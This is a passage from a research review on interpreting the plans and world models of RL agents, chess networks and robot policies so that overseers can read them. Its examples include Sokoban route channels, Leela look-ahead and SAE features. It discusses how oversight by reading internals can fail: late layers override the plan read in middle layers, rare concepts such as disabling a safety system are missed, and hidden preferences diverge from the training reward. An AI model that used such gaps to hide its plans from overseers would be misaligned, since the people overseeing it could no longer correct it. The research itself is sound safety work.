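Steering is the kind of edit in the earlier lava example, which adds a probe's direction to a latent state. The simplest version adds the probe's weights $p$ to the state $h$. This raises the probe's score, $p \cdot h$, by the same amount whatever it was before, which may be too little to matter or more than necessary. Taufeeque and colleagues instead pick a target score $\alpha$ and make the smallest change that reaches it:

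$$h' = h + \frac{p}{\lVert p \rVert^2}\,\max(0,\ \alpha - p \cdot h)$$

Suppose $p = (3, 4)$ and $h = (1, 1)$, which gives a score of 7, and the target is 30. The score has to rise by 23 and $\lVert p \rVert^2$ is 25, so the edit adds $23/25 = 0.92$ times $p$. The new state is $(3.76, 4.68)$, which scores 30. A state that already scores above 30 is not changed. The team had to try several targets, because one that is too low has no effect and one that is too high can make the system act at random.

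Steering experiments need a control, because almost any large enough change to a model's internal state will affect its predictions. Zhang steered the Atari model IRIS along the probe directions for the ball and the paddle in Breakout. Larger shifts changed the model's predictions more, with a correlation of 0.97, and the paddle direction had about 16 times the effect of the ball directions. Zhang concludes that the model uses these directions, but reports no comparison with random directions, where larger shifts would probably also have larger effects. The experiment also measured only how much the predictions changed, not whether the predicted ball moved to the position set by the edit.

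Activation patching doesn't need a probe. Researchers could use it, for example, to look for where a driving agent stores the fact that a pedestrian is stepping off the kerb.

1. They make two versions of a scene, one with the pedestrian and one without, run the system on both, and save all the internal activity.
2. They run the version with the pedestrian again, but at one place in the network they replace the activity with what they saved from the other version.
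3. They let the rest of the run continue and measure how far the agent's preference for braking has fallen.
4. They undo the replacement and repeat the test at every other place.

Researchers often measure the fall in log odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability of the action. If replacing the state at one place sharply reduces the preference for braking, that place held information about the pedestrian that the decision depended on. Patching can therefore locate an unlabelled state, and the difference between the two scenes, which a person still has to think of, suggests a label for it.

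### Editing a planned route in Sokoban

In Sokoban, a player in a warehouse has to push four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that learned the game from reward over 250 million moves. The agent was never trained to predict the next state and has no separate world model. Its network has three layers, which it runs three times before each move. Each layer has 32 channels, and each channel is a grid with one number for every square of the 8-by-8 board, so the part of the memory that the team probed has 6,144 numbers. A network of the same design that Taufeeque's team trained has 1.29 million parameters.

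Bush and colleagues guessed that the agent would plan square by square, so they probed for two facts about every square: the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either answer could be "never." A probe for one square took only 32 numbers as input but did far better than probes given the raw board.

When the researchers drew the answers for all 64 squares as arrows, the arrows joined up into routes from boxes to targets. Over the first few moves, several routes grew at once, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Some early routes could not work, such as those that sent two boxes to the same target, but these changed within a few steps. Routes formed even in levels with the agent removed, though the researchers couldn't explain why some of these later faded.

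The researchers tested whether the agent's behaviour depended on the arrows by building levels with a short route and a long one. Without interference, the agent took the short route. They then added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares of the short route, at every step, and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. They counted an attempt as successful if the agent solved the level by the long route. The two routes were for the agent's own walk in 200 levels and for a box in another 200. The table gives the success rates for edits to each layer, with random vectors of similar length as a control.

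| Edited layer | Agent's walk, probe vectors | Agent's walk, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors did surprisingly well, perhaps because any disturbance along the short route can be enough to divert the agent from it. Their results varied widely from one random set to the next. The probe vectors clearly did better, but their 56% success rate is less impressive when compared with this control.

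These levels were simple and handmade. Taufeeque and colleagues ran a stricter test on difficult standard levels, editing only the square that a box, a target or the agent occupied at that moment. In their "best case" measure, an edit succeeds if it can produce at least one of the alternative moves without leaving a box obviously stuck.

| What the probe predicts | Probe's F1 | Edits that worked, average | Edits that worked, best case |
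|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of the next push from each square | 86.4% | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent's next move from each square | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Which box comes next | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Which target comes next | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The network's behaviour clearly depends on its record of future pushes. The figures in the other rows may be low because the network does not use that information, or because the probe found a direction that only partly matches the one the network uses.

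The effects of the edits also wore off. When the team steered the network towards a worse plan and then stopped editing, the network usually formed a better plan and followed that instead. Vetoing a plan this way would therefore require keeping the edit in place.

The probe for box pushes predicted at least 90% of them 50 steps in advance, but plans are poor at the start of a level, so an overseer who reads one too early will see an unfinished plan. The agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward. The probe's F1 was 51% at the start of such a circle, compared with 68% at similar moments without one, and it then improved faster than usual. When the researchers made the network compute for six steps before its first move, about three quarters of the early circles disappeared. The circles therefore seem to give the network extra time to plan.

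### How the network builds its plan

A year later, in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) inspected all 96 channels of the 1.29-million-parameter network by hand and found that they could read most of the plan without a probe. In a "box right" channel, a high value on a square means that a box on that square will move right. Twenty channels record future pushes, ten record the agent's future moves, and 29 combine several directions. The team calls these 59 the path channels. Of the other 37, eight mark objects such as targets, eight pick out the next move, and 21 have no label.

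The researchers tested this sorting by erasing what a group of channels had stored from the previous step. Erasing the path channels cut the share of levels solved by 58%, while erasing the other 37 channels cut it by 11%. There are more path channels, but erasing only 37 of them, chosen at random, still cut the share by 41%.

Editing the channels directly also settled one of the puzzles that the probes had left. Edits to the channels for the agent's own moves changed its next action as intended 53% of the time, compared with at most 21% for edits using the probe, so the network was using the information after all. According to Taufeeque and colleagues, the probes had given weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. A failed edit along a probe direction is therefore only weak evidence that the planner ignores the information.

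Knowing the channels, the team could look at the weights that connect them. The network applies the same small grid of weights, called a kernel, at every square to combine it with its neighbours. A plan takes shape roughly like this:

1. Kernels that read the board place a few arrows next to the boxes, the agent and the targets.
2. Extension kernels copy an arrow to the next square along, forwards from a box or backwards from a target. The kernels that turn a corner are weaker, so a route tends to run straight until something stops it.
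3. Walls put negative values into the channels. The extension kernels carry these back along the route as well, which erases the steps that led to the dead end and lets another route grow.
4. Where two routes compete for the same square, each suppresses the other, and the stronger one survives.

The team checked the third step on a level where a route ran into a wall. When they changed the wall's negative value to a positive one, the network drew its route straight through the wall. In a larger test on 512 levels, the same edit prevented the erasure 85% of the time in channels for distant moves, but only 49% of the time in channels for the next ten or so moves, where negative values also have other functions.

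The mechanism also suggested a repair that a list of labels for the channels would not have. On zigzag levels of 16 by 16 squares or more, the network failed because the arrows faded before the route was complete. Multiplying the weights that maintain the plan by 1.2 let it solve zigzags of up to 25 by 25.

The researchers found that the network's preferences differ slightly from its training reward. Each step reduces the reward by 0.1 points, so a shorter route earns more, but nothing in the path channels counts steps. The network normally takes the shorter route because that route connects first. When the team started the network with two routes already drawn, each two squares short of the target, it chose the one with 13 steps over the one with 7. An overseer who watched only ordinary games would probably have concluded that the network prefers short routes.

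In 2024, Taufeeque's team tentatively concluded that the network does not search, meaning that it does not generate several plans and pick the most valuable. They had found no coexisting plans and no value attached to each plan. The competing routes found in 2025 supply much of that missing evidence, and the researchers now compare an arrow's strength to a value, though an imperfect one.

Four more networks, trained from different random starts, had similar channels and kernels. The team labelled their channels automatically, giving a channel a label if its values predicted a certain kind of future move well enough. On the original network, this method agreed fairly well with the hand labels for box and agent channels, with an F1 of 74%, so labelling can be automated once somebody knows what the labels should be.

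The account is still incomplete. The agent sometimes does part of the work for one box, switches to another and then returns, and the researchers don't know what triggers the switch. Moving an obstacle slightly or moving the agent one square can also change the chosen plan for no apparent reason. More than a fifth of the channels (21) are still unlabelled, even though this is one of the most thoroughly studied planning networks. The team thinks these channels have little effect on how the network plays.

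### Look-ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero is the strongest chess engine based on a neural network. In normal play, it explores future positions using the real rules of chess and a tree search guided by a network. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network that proposes moves, without the search. This network has 109 million parameters and achieves a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess with a single pass over the current position.

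Leela's network keeps a separate vector for each of the 64 squares through all 15 layers, so the researchers could patch one square at a time. From 900,000 puzzles, they kept about 22,500 that Leela solved but a smaller version of it didn't. In one of them, White gives up a knight on g6, a pawn takes it, and White's rook delivers checkmate on h4. A network that relied on familiar patterns in the current position would be unlikely to treat h4 differently from other squares.

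For each puzzle, the team altered one detail of the position, choosing changes that strongly affected Leela's preferred move but had little effect on the weaker network's, so that patching would pick up more than simple rules of thumb. The altered square mattered most in the early layers, and the square where White's second move would land, h4 in this example, mattered most in the middle layers. Replacing the activity there in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to turn a probability of 50% into 13%. Among the remaining squares, the largest average drop was 0.55, which would turn 50% into about 37%.

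The researchers also found a component that often copies information from the later move's landing square to the first move's landing square. Setting one number in this component to zero, out of about 1.5 million similar numbers in the network, lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A probe predicted the player's second move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on an untrained copy of the network.

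Jenner and colleagues selected positions that reward thinking ahead and traced only one line of play in each. Cruz (2025) extended their work in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* and found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line. How far it looks ahead depends heavily on the position.

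A network can also work out a plan internally and then do something else. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) passed Leela's internal activity after each layer through the network's output stage to see which move the network would choose if it stopped there. In 8,648 puzzles that met nearly the same criteria as Jenner's, the winning move ranked first at some intermediate layer, but the network's final output was a different move. Almost half of these puzzles ended in checkmate.

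The network still showed all the signs of look-ahead in these puzzles. Patching the landing square of the later move still had an unusually large effect, and a probe could still decode that move. In 97% of cases, the network's estimate of its winning chances was higher after the correct move than after the one it chose. The network still solved 63% of the puzzles just before the last stage of its last layer, so most of the errors arose at the very end. The correct move usually involved a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quiet move instead.

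Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers bias the network towards safe play, which is sensible in most games. When they steered the network against that bias, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles. This is good evidence that the bias had overridden the winning move, though steering the network this way in every game would presumably make it play worse in some positions where caution is right.

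An overseer who had read the sacrifice and the checkmate in Leela's middle layers would have predicted the wrong move. That error is harmless in chess, but it would matter if an overseer read a safe plan in a network's middle layers and a later layer replaced it with a dangerous one. Reading closer to the output reduces this risk but reveals less about the future. In the Sokoban network, edits to the channels nearest the output controlled the next action 99.7% of the time, but those channels represent only that action.

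### Concepts that players did not already have

In the Sokoban and Leela experiments, the researchers knew that they were looking for future moves. Two earlier papers studied concepts in AlphaZero, the program whose design Leela follows. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath et al., 2022) looked for concepts that human players already use. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut et al., 2023) extracted candidate concepts that players lacked and taught some of them to grandmasters by showing them example positions. The grandmasters became better at solving positions of the same kind.

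This is encouraging, since it suggests that people can learn from examples at least some of the states that have no human counterpart. But the teaching required some of the world's best players and a game in which a strong engine can check the answers. A world model of the kind Byrnes describes would contain concepts from every field, many without a comparable source of correct answers. People can also solve the positions without being able to state the concept, which an overseer would need to do to explain why a plan is dangerous.

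### Systems with a separate world model

The Sokoban agent plans inside its policy network, and so does Leela's network when it runs without search. When AlphaZero and Leela search, they use hand-written rules of chess. None of these systems has the separate, learned world model that Forch wants to keep. IRIS and DreamerV3 have one, but researchers have done far less intervention work on them.

In *Reverse-Engineering Memory in DreamerV3*, Sobotka, Ijspeert and Bellegarda (2025) looked for the parts of the DreamerV3 agent that store memories and act on them. They searched automatically for circuits, small sets of connections that can do the job of the whole network. Some circuits kept full performance on the task with as little as 0.16% of the original parameters. Edits that used these circuits changed the agent's behaviour as intended 90% of the time on average.

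If larger agents also contain circuits this small, people could have far less to inspect. But a circuit is only a list of important connections, and somebody still has to work out what they compute. The 0.16% figure also calls for caution, because choosing which connections to keep is itself a form of training, so the search may partly create a skill as well as locate one. The circuits also improved copies of the agent that had not finished training. The paper takes this as a sign that the circuits form early, but it would also be consistent with the selection adding some of the skill.

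A separate world model lets researchers test each use of a state on its own. In DreamerV3, they could give an edited state to the actor alone to see whether it chooses a different action, then to the dynamics predictor alone to see whether the rollout changes in the way the label implies. Editing the colour of the sky might change only the decoder's picture, in which case an overseer could safely ignore that state. Such tests are much harder in the Sokoban network, because the same channels hold the plan, part of the information about what a push does, and something like a value for each route.

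Scale is an obvious obstacle to repeating the Sokoban work on a large world model, because researchers can inspect 96 channels by hand but not ten million nodes. The layout of the Sokoban network may have helped as much as its small size. Each channel lines up with the board to within a square or two, so the researchers could lay it over a picture of the level and see a route. DreamerV3's memory is a plain list of numbers with no such layout. The rules of the game were also known, so anyone could recognise an arrow pointing through a wall as a mistake. An error in a model's beliefs about a person or a market would be much harder to spot.

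The Sokoban results also matter for Forch's plan to keep only the part of an agent that models the world, which works best if all the agent's knowledge of consequences is in that part. The Sokoban agent's policy network learned what a push does, without any training to predict. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* suggests that the policy and value networks of an agent such as DreamerV3 may also hold predictive information. An overseer who mapped only the world model of such an agent would miss whatever planning its policy network does.

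## Naming states in video and robot models that produce no text

Researchers could label the Sokoban network's channels by comparing them with the board. In language models, they name an SAE feature from the passages that activate it or from the words it makes the model more likely to produce. A robot policy produces motor commands and a JEPA produces predicted latent states, so researchers can't name features in either one from output words.

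A language model's last step multiplies its internal state by a matrix $W_U$, which has one row for each word in the vocabulary, to score every possible next word. Researchers can label a feature by multiplying its direction $d$ by the same matrix and taking the top-scoring words in $W_U d$.

*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) describes the same gap in reward models, which read text but output only a score for how good an answer is. Nadaf replaced the vocabulary with the one direction that raises the score. This can show whether something inside the model counts for or against an answer, but not what it is about. The contributions calculated this way were also a poor guide to importance. In two reward models, their rank correlations with the measured effects of interventions were −0.26 and −0.03.

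Researchers can still look at the inputs that activate a feature, but images are harder to interpret than sentences. A frame in which a gripper closes on a bowl also shows the table, the bowl's colour and the lowered arm, and the feature could stand for any of these. Testing a label is also slow, because the robot has to attempt the whole task again.

Many robot models are built on top of a language model, so their internal directions might still correspond to words. Häon and colleagues proposed using these directions to steer robots. Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, tried the method on a real arm with red and yellow chips. The instruction, "Approach the chips", named no colour, and they added directions associated with words such as "crimson" or "golden" to the model's internal activity. Over ten runs per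 condition, the results overlapped with those for random directions. Naming the colour in the instruction worked better. Finding a direction associated with the word "red" therefore doesn't show that the robot uses that direction to find red things.

### Finding events in a robot's movements

Jin and colleagues developed a different method that starts from what the robot does. They tested it on OpenVLA and π0.5, two vision-language-action policies, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. OpenVLA describes each action with seven tokens, each selecting one of 256 levels. π0.5 has a vision-language backbone and a separate "action expert" that generates a continuous stretch of movement. Neither has a separate world model, so the experiments cover naming states but not reading predictions. The tasks, such as putting a bowl on a stove, came from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark.

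The team first trained SAEs on the policies' internal activity, with about 64 features active at a time. To find key moments, they used only the path of the gripper, not the SAEs. An algorithm selected the fewest points on the path such that straight lines between them stayed close to it. If the gripper travels to a bowl, drops, rises and moves across to a plate, the corners of that path become the key moments. Attempts had between four and seven key moments on average.

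Next, the team grouped similar moments from different attempts at the same task. The grouping used position, the appearance of five frames around the moment, whether the gripper was open, and how much of the attempt had passed. Position alone wasn't enough because a gripper can pick something up and put it down in nearly the same place. After discarding groups that occurred in fewer than half of the attempts, the team had 173 recurring events for OpenVLA and 172 for π0.5. The team used a version of Google's Gemini to label each OpenVLA event from clips, with a short phrase and a phase such as "contact".

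To connect features to events, the team compared each feature's activity with three templates: a brief pulse at the key moment, a step up and a step down. If $z_{t+\delta}$ is the feature's activity $\delta$ steps after key moment $t$, the score for one template is

$$s = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_{\delta=-5}^{5} \tilde q(\delta)\, z_{t+\delta}\Big)$$

where $\tilde q$ is the template after subtracting its mean and scaling it to unit length. Suppose a feature is 0 until the gripper closes and 1 from then on. It scores 1.65 against the step up and 0.26 against the pulse. A feature that is always 1 scores 0 against all three, however strongly it is active. The team kept the best template for each event and attempt, then averaged over attempts and events to rank the features.

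Researchers could combine this score, which favours states that change when something has happened, with Forch's perturbation test, which favours states that stay the same when nothing important has changed. A good candidate for "the gripper is holding something" should switch on when the gripper grasps an object, whatever the lighting. But the method can miss anything that leaves the gripper's path unchanged. For example, a cup that slips from the gripper may not produce a key moment, although an overseer would want to know about it.

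### What the SAEs lost

Before relying on the features, Jin and colleagues checked whether the SAEs had captured what the policies needed. They replaced a layer's activity with the SAE's reconstruction of it and had the robot attempt its tasks.

| Where the copy replaced the activity | Variation captured by the copy | Success without the SAE | Success with the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 0 | 91.1% | 68.0% | 0.0% |
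| OpenVLA, layer 16 | 99.9% | 68.0% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA, layer 24 | 99.8% | 68.0% | 0.2% |
| OpenVLA, layer 31 | 99.5% | 68.0% | 34.8% |
| π0.5 backbone, four layers | 96.3–99.6% | 96.8% | 95.8–97.8% |
| π0.5 action expert, four layers | 95.9–99.7% | 96.4% | 95.8–97.2% |

In the second row, the robot never succeeded even though the copy captured 99.9% of the variation. According to the team, this is because a small error early in the network can push an OpenVLA token to a different level, and such errors add up as the robot moves. Failed attempts typically ended with the arm almost still. The camera then kept showing the same scene, so nothing prompted the policy to move again. π0.5 tolerated small errors much better, probably because its actions are continuous.

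These SAEs would have seemed trustworthy if judged only by how much variation they captured. The team used layer 31 for the remaining OpenVLA experiments, although the SAE's copy at that layer still halved the success rate.

### What happened when the team silenced features

The edits themselves avoided this problem. To scale feature $i$ by a factor $\alpha$, the team changed only that feature's contribution to the original activity $h$:

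$$h' = h + (\alpha - 1)\, z_i\, d_i$$

Here $z_i$ is the feature's current activity and $d_i$ is its direction. Setting $\alpha = 0$ silences the feature but keeps everything the SAE did not reconstruct. The team silenced one feature at a time throughout each attempt and averaged the results over the top five features for OpenVLA and the top three for π0.5.

| Where the team silenced a feature | No edit | Top features by event score | Most active features | Random features |
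|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 31 | 68.0% | 48.8% | 63.5% | 68.7% |
| π0.5 backbone, layer 11 | 96.8% | 94.2% | 94.0% | 95.8% |
| π0.5 action expert, layer 11 | 96.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 88.3% |
| π0.5 action expert, layer 17 | 96.4% | 15.2% | 0.0% | 89.3% |

For OpenVLA, the features found by the event score mattered more than the most active ones. In the action expert, silencing almost any highly ranked feature made the robot fail, so the test can't distinguish a feature for grasping from one that the arm needs all the time. Silencing single features in the backbone had little effect, but silencing 16 at once in its first layer cut success on one group of tasks from 98% to 8%.

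If a feature stood for an event in one task, silencing it should reduce success on that task more than on others. The team tested this with features chosen from 30 events. In OpenVLA, success fell by 17.8 percentage points on the task that supplied the event and by 17.3 points on a different task. A milder edit to the action expert gave a similar result. These features probably serve movements that many tasks share, such as reaching or grasping. "Grasping" could still be a correct label, but "grasping the cream cheese" would be too narrow.

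SAE features also had only a small advantage over simpler directions. When the team reduced the selected feature in layer 17 of the action expert to 60% of its activity, success fell from 99% to 77%. An edit of equal size along a principal component (one of the directions in which the activity varies most) lowered success to 79.5%, and one along a random direction lowered it to 89%. In OpenVLA, none of these milder edits had a detectable effect.

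Some edits changed how the robot did a task without making it fail. Amplifying one feature by half made it lift a bowl 7.2 cm higher, and another feature added 6.1 cm on a different task, with every attempt still successful. The team had picked the second feature at random, so a higher lift alone may not justify labelling either one "lift height". Amplifying a third feature made the robot lift the bowl slightly higher under the normal instruction, but not when the instruction had nothing to do with the bowl. This feature seems to adjust a lift that is already under way, so "lift the bowl" would be the wrong name for it.

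A label may also apply to only one SAE. When the team retrained SAEs from different random starts, at most two of the top five features in one matched those in another. Researchers who retrain the SAE would have to match its features to the old ones or label them again.

The method automatically labels events, not features. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the meaning of individual features is still unclear, and Gemini's phrases played no part in the ranking. Swann and colleagues report labelling features in a similar study of robot policies. They used activity statistics to select features, then watched recordings of the robot alongside each feature's activity and wrote labels by hand. Human viewers can notice a slipping cup that a path-based method would miss. But they have to review each feature separately, and seeing a feature switch on during a grasp doesn't show that it controls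 the grasp.

At layer 31 of OpenVLA, about 2,600 features were active at least once in each group of tasks. Labelling that many features at five minutes of video each would take one person over 200 hours, and that covers only a single layer and a narrow set of household jobs. The event ranking would help the labeller decide which features to watch first.

Because the results differed so much between the two policies, researchers have to repeat many of these checks for each design. *One Lens, Many Worlds* (Challagundla, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) presents WorldModelLens, a toolkit with a common interface for world models built in different ways. The interface is "capability-typed", so the available operations depend on what a model contains. For instance, DreamerV3 has a decoder that can draw a latent state, while a JEPA doesn't. A shared toolkit could save a lot of programming and make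 results easier to compare, but researchers would still need a source of names for the states.

### Turning video states into symbols

A video encoder such as V-JEPA 2 takes no actions, so there is no gripper to follow. In *Probing the Latent World*, Liu (2026) tried to convert its latent states into a small set of discrete symbols that people could count and compare. Liu ran 48 short videos of archery, bowling, kite flying, high jumping and marching through the frozen encoder, which produced 1,568 vectors per video. A separate module learned eight numbered reference vectors and replaced each of the encoder's vectors with the number of the nearest reference vector.

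Five of the eight symbols were used, and symbol 5 was the most common for all five activities. Liu reports statistically significant differences between activities, but argues that the activities have a common core in the encoder because they share physical structure, such as gravity and the way human bodies move.

The evidence for those differences is very weak. Symbol 5 dominated essentially all the archery videos and about 90% of the bowling videos. With at most ten videos per activity, that difference comes from a single video. Marching differed more, with other symbols dominating about three videos in ten, but even three against none would give a p-value of about 0.2 in Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small samples. Liu got much smaller p-values by treating patches of the same video as independent observations, but acknowledges that they are not independent.

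The single dominant symbol probably reflects the tiny codebook as well as the encoder, since probes can recover speed and direction from V-JEPA 2 in detail. Even with a larger codebook, the symbols would still be numbers. Liu says that symbol 5 has no meaning of its own, and that someone would have to establish one by finding the conditions under which it appears. An SAE feature requires the same work.

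### Supplying the names before training

Developers could avoid the naming problem by deciding in advance what the latent states stand for. *Neurosymbolic Learning of Interpretable World Models* (Andreoni, Ronzani and colleagues, 2026) describes this approach in two small grid games. In the harder one, the player has to avoid lava, step on a button to open a door and reach a goal in another room. The latent state has one number between 0 and 1 for every concept in every square, such as "lava in this square".

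The researchers supplied the list of concepts, the size of the grid and the complete rules of the game. For each recorded game, they also supplied whether the player reached the goal, whether it stepped on lava and whether it opened the door. They did not label where anything was in the images, so the system had to learn this from the rules during training. For example, if the player tries to move right but stays in the same square, there must be a wall or the closed door on the right.

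The system treats such a rule as partly true or false, so that training can improve it gradually. If $\alpha$ is the truth of the condition (the player tried to move and stayed put) and $\beta$ the truth of the conclusion (there is a wall), the truth of the rule is

$$1 - \alpha + \alpha\beta$$

With $\alpha = 0.9$ and $\beta = 0.2$, this comes to 0.28. Training can raise it to 1 by setting $\beta$ to 1, which means the model recognises the wall, or by setting $\alpha$ to 0, for instance by placing the player in no square at all. Andreoni and colleagues ruled out the second route by preventing training from adjusting the condition. Without this restriction, the average F1 for the concepts in the harder game fell from 1.00 to 0.25. A variable that a developer has named "player" can therefore fail to track the player, so names chosen in advance still need checking against known facts.

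With the block and one other safeguard, the method identified the concepts almost perfectly, even with only 50 recorded games. Its rollouts stayed accurate for 40 steps because they used the supplied rules rather than learned predictions. A probe reading the state of LeWM, the JEPA from the earlier probing experiments, also scored almost perfectly at first. After 40 predicted steps, its F1 for the player and the door had fallen to 0.86 with 3,200 training games and to 0.57 with 50.

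The planner solved 96% of the harder levels. The researchers then changed the game so that the door kept opening and closing. After they gave the planner the new door rules, it solved 95% without retraining. LeWM solved 7%, but it had no information about the change.

An overseer could read a plan in this system directly, because every predicted step is a list of named facts. But people have to know the rules beforehand, and those rules already form a complete world model. The system learns only to recognise objects in images. The games are deterministic, and every image shows the whole state. For Byrnes's network, somebody would have to write down millions of concepts and the relations between them, including which hubcaps go with which tyres. This approach looks more promising for a short list of safety-relevant concepts inside a larger learned model. Andreoni and colleagues suggest a broadly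 similar hybrid as future work.

### Learning equations without names

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, who found that agents can succeed with unfaithful world models, also worked on a model intended to be faithful. *world2vec* (Schmidt, Gonzalez Laiz and colleagues, 2026) trains this model on images and actions, without rewards or labels. The model learns how fast each latent variable is changing, and training compares its predictions with the encoded observations up to 40 steps ahead. To plan, it also needs images of the goal.

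The model has about 300,000 parameters, compared with 17 million for the DreamerV3 model in the study. Its average latent rollout consistency after one second was 97.7%, compared with 52.3% for DreamerV3 and 15.5% for TD-MPC2. It controlled the pendulum and the two-jointed arm well from images, but it failed at CartPole, where its reward was 232 and DreamerV3's was 899.

CartPole also shows why consistent rollouts aren't enough. One version of world2vec had 89% consistency there, but a probe explained only 39% of the variation in the true state.

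In a second set of experiments, Schmidt and colleagues replaced the network that predicts change with an equation that a person can read. The equation is a sum of simple terms, such as $z_1$, $z_1^2$ and $z_1 z_2$, and they penalised the coefficients so that most would become zero. They tested this on 71 chaotic systems, using scrambled versions of each system's variables as input. For many systems, the learned variables matched the true ones up to a linear transformation, especially when the systems were noisy. With the strongest noise, the median $R^2$ was 0.97.

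However, a readable equation doesn't identify its variables. Take a weight on a spring, with position $x$ and velocity $v$, in units where $\dot x = v$ and $\dot v = -x$. A model might instead learn the blends $u = x + v$ and $w = x - v$, which follow

$$\dot u = -w, \qquad \dot w = u$$

These equations are as short as the originals, so simplicity gives no reason to prefer position and velocity. Schmidt and colleagues used the true variables to work out how to convert the equations for one of their best systems into familiar form. A simulator can supply those variables, but for a model of something nobody has measured, researchers might have a correct law and still not know what it describes.

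Ruthenis more ambitiously aims to build a standalone symbolic world model instead of decoding one from a trained network. The approach is appealing because nobody would have to list the concepts beforehand. But people could read the result only if its symbols matched concepts they have or can learn, so the plan depends heavily on the natural abstraction hypothesis. It is still a research proposal, so it can't yet be compared with the work on grid games and chaotic systems.

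Making a world model easier to interpret may also make it less efficient. *AI in a vat* (2025) studies world models that a scientist uses to test an AI agent, and finds a fundamental trade-off between such a model's efficiency and its interpretability. The most efficient versions use quasi-probabilities, which act like probabilities but can be negative. Nobody can sample futures from such a model, so an overseer couldn't use it to run a policy forward and watch for trouble, as Forch proposes. The result doesn't show how much efficiency a learned model like DreamerV3 would lose by being interpretable. If the loss is large, Byrnes's worry about careful firms losing to careless ones applies here too.

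## How the task compares with interpreting large language models

Byrnes's imaginary network has ten million unnamed nodes, which is no longer an extraordinary number to label. Researchers have extracted more features than that from a single language model, and other AI models can draft a label for each one for less than a cent. Forch had this line of work in mind when he predicted that a brain-like world model would be easier to map than the models Anthropic studies. He expects it to be compact and aligned with the human mind, and he thinks interpreting it would be a much smaller job than working out the brain's learning algorithms and scaling them up to superintelligence. Nobody has a brain-like world model to try this on, so the prediction has to rest on how far researchers have got with language models and which of the difficulties they met there would also arise with a world model.

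### Dictionaries with millions of entries

In 2023 Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* applied a sparse autoencoder to a toy language model with one layer of 512 neurons. It found more than 4,000 features, many of which each seemed to represent one thing. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* (2026) describes the excitement that followed and a feature that seemed to represent God.

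*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) tried the same method on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a model in public use. The largest of its three dictionaries had about 34 million features. Roughly 65% never switched on in a large sample of text, leaving about 12 million that did, slightly more than the number of nodes in Byrnes's example. Fewer than 300 features were active on a typical word, and the dictionary reproduced at least 65% of the variation in the layer's activity.

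To check coverage, the team looked in the dictionary for features representing the boroughs of London. Claude could list all the boroughs, but the dictionary had features for only about 60% of them. Whether a concept got its own feature depended largely on how often it came up in the training text. The team estimated that capturing a concept that appears once in a billion words or word fragments would take a dictionary of about a billion working features. Some of the concepts an overseer cares about most, such as a way to disable one particular safety system, are probably that rare.

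OpenAI trained a dictionary of 16 million features on GPT-4 in the same year. When the researchers replaced GPT-4's activity with the dictionary's copy, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. The OpenVLA robot did much worse: it stopped moving when Jin and colleagues ran it on a copy of its activity. But a tenfold difference in computing power can separate a leading model from its predecessor, so the copy may lose much of what the leading model gained. A plan that relied on that extra knowledge might not show up in the features.

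By 2025 researchers had become less optimistic. According to Astral Codex Ten, different teams that mapped the same model got different results, and features that had seemed precise turned out to be vague. A "God" feature might respond to any awe-inspiring text, or to text with no visible connection to religion. When researchers used the maps for practical jobs such as detecting lies, simpler methods generally did as well or better.

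### What ten million labels would cost

Twelve million features are too many for people to label by hand. OpenAI had published a way to automate the job in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), which used GPT-4 to label the neurons of GPT-2 XL, a much older model.

1. GPT-4 read passages of text with the neuron's activity marked on every word, and proposed a label.
2. GPT-4 then received the label and some fresh passages, without the activity, and guessed how active the neuron would be on each word.
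3. The label's score was the correlation between the guesses and the real activity. A perfect label scores 1 and a useless one about 0.

Only 1.7% of the model's 307,200 neurons got a label that scored above 0.7. A label that scores 0.7 accounts for about half of the variation in a neuron's activity, since $0.7^2 = 0.49$. Huang and colleagues later examined the method's highest-confidence labels and found high error rates and little sign that changing a neuron affected the model in the way its label implied.

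Guessing a number for every word is also expensive. EleutherAI, an open research group, found a cheaper test. The scoring model is given a label and a mixture of passages, and picks out the ones that should activate the feature. EleutherAI's *Open Source Automated Interpretability for Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2024) estimates the price of labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 features. The last column of this table extends those prices to Byrnes's ten million nodes.

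| Method | 1.5 million features | Price per feature | 10 million states |
|---|---|---|---|
| New method, with Llama 3.1 | $1,300 | $0.0009 | $8,700 |
| New method, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $8,500 | $0.0057 | $57,000 |
| Earlier methods, with Claude | about $200,000 | $0.13 | $1.3 million |

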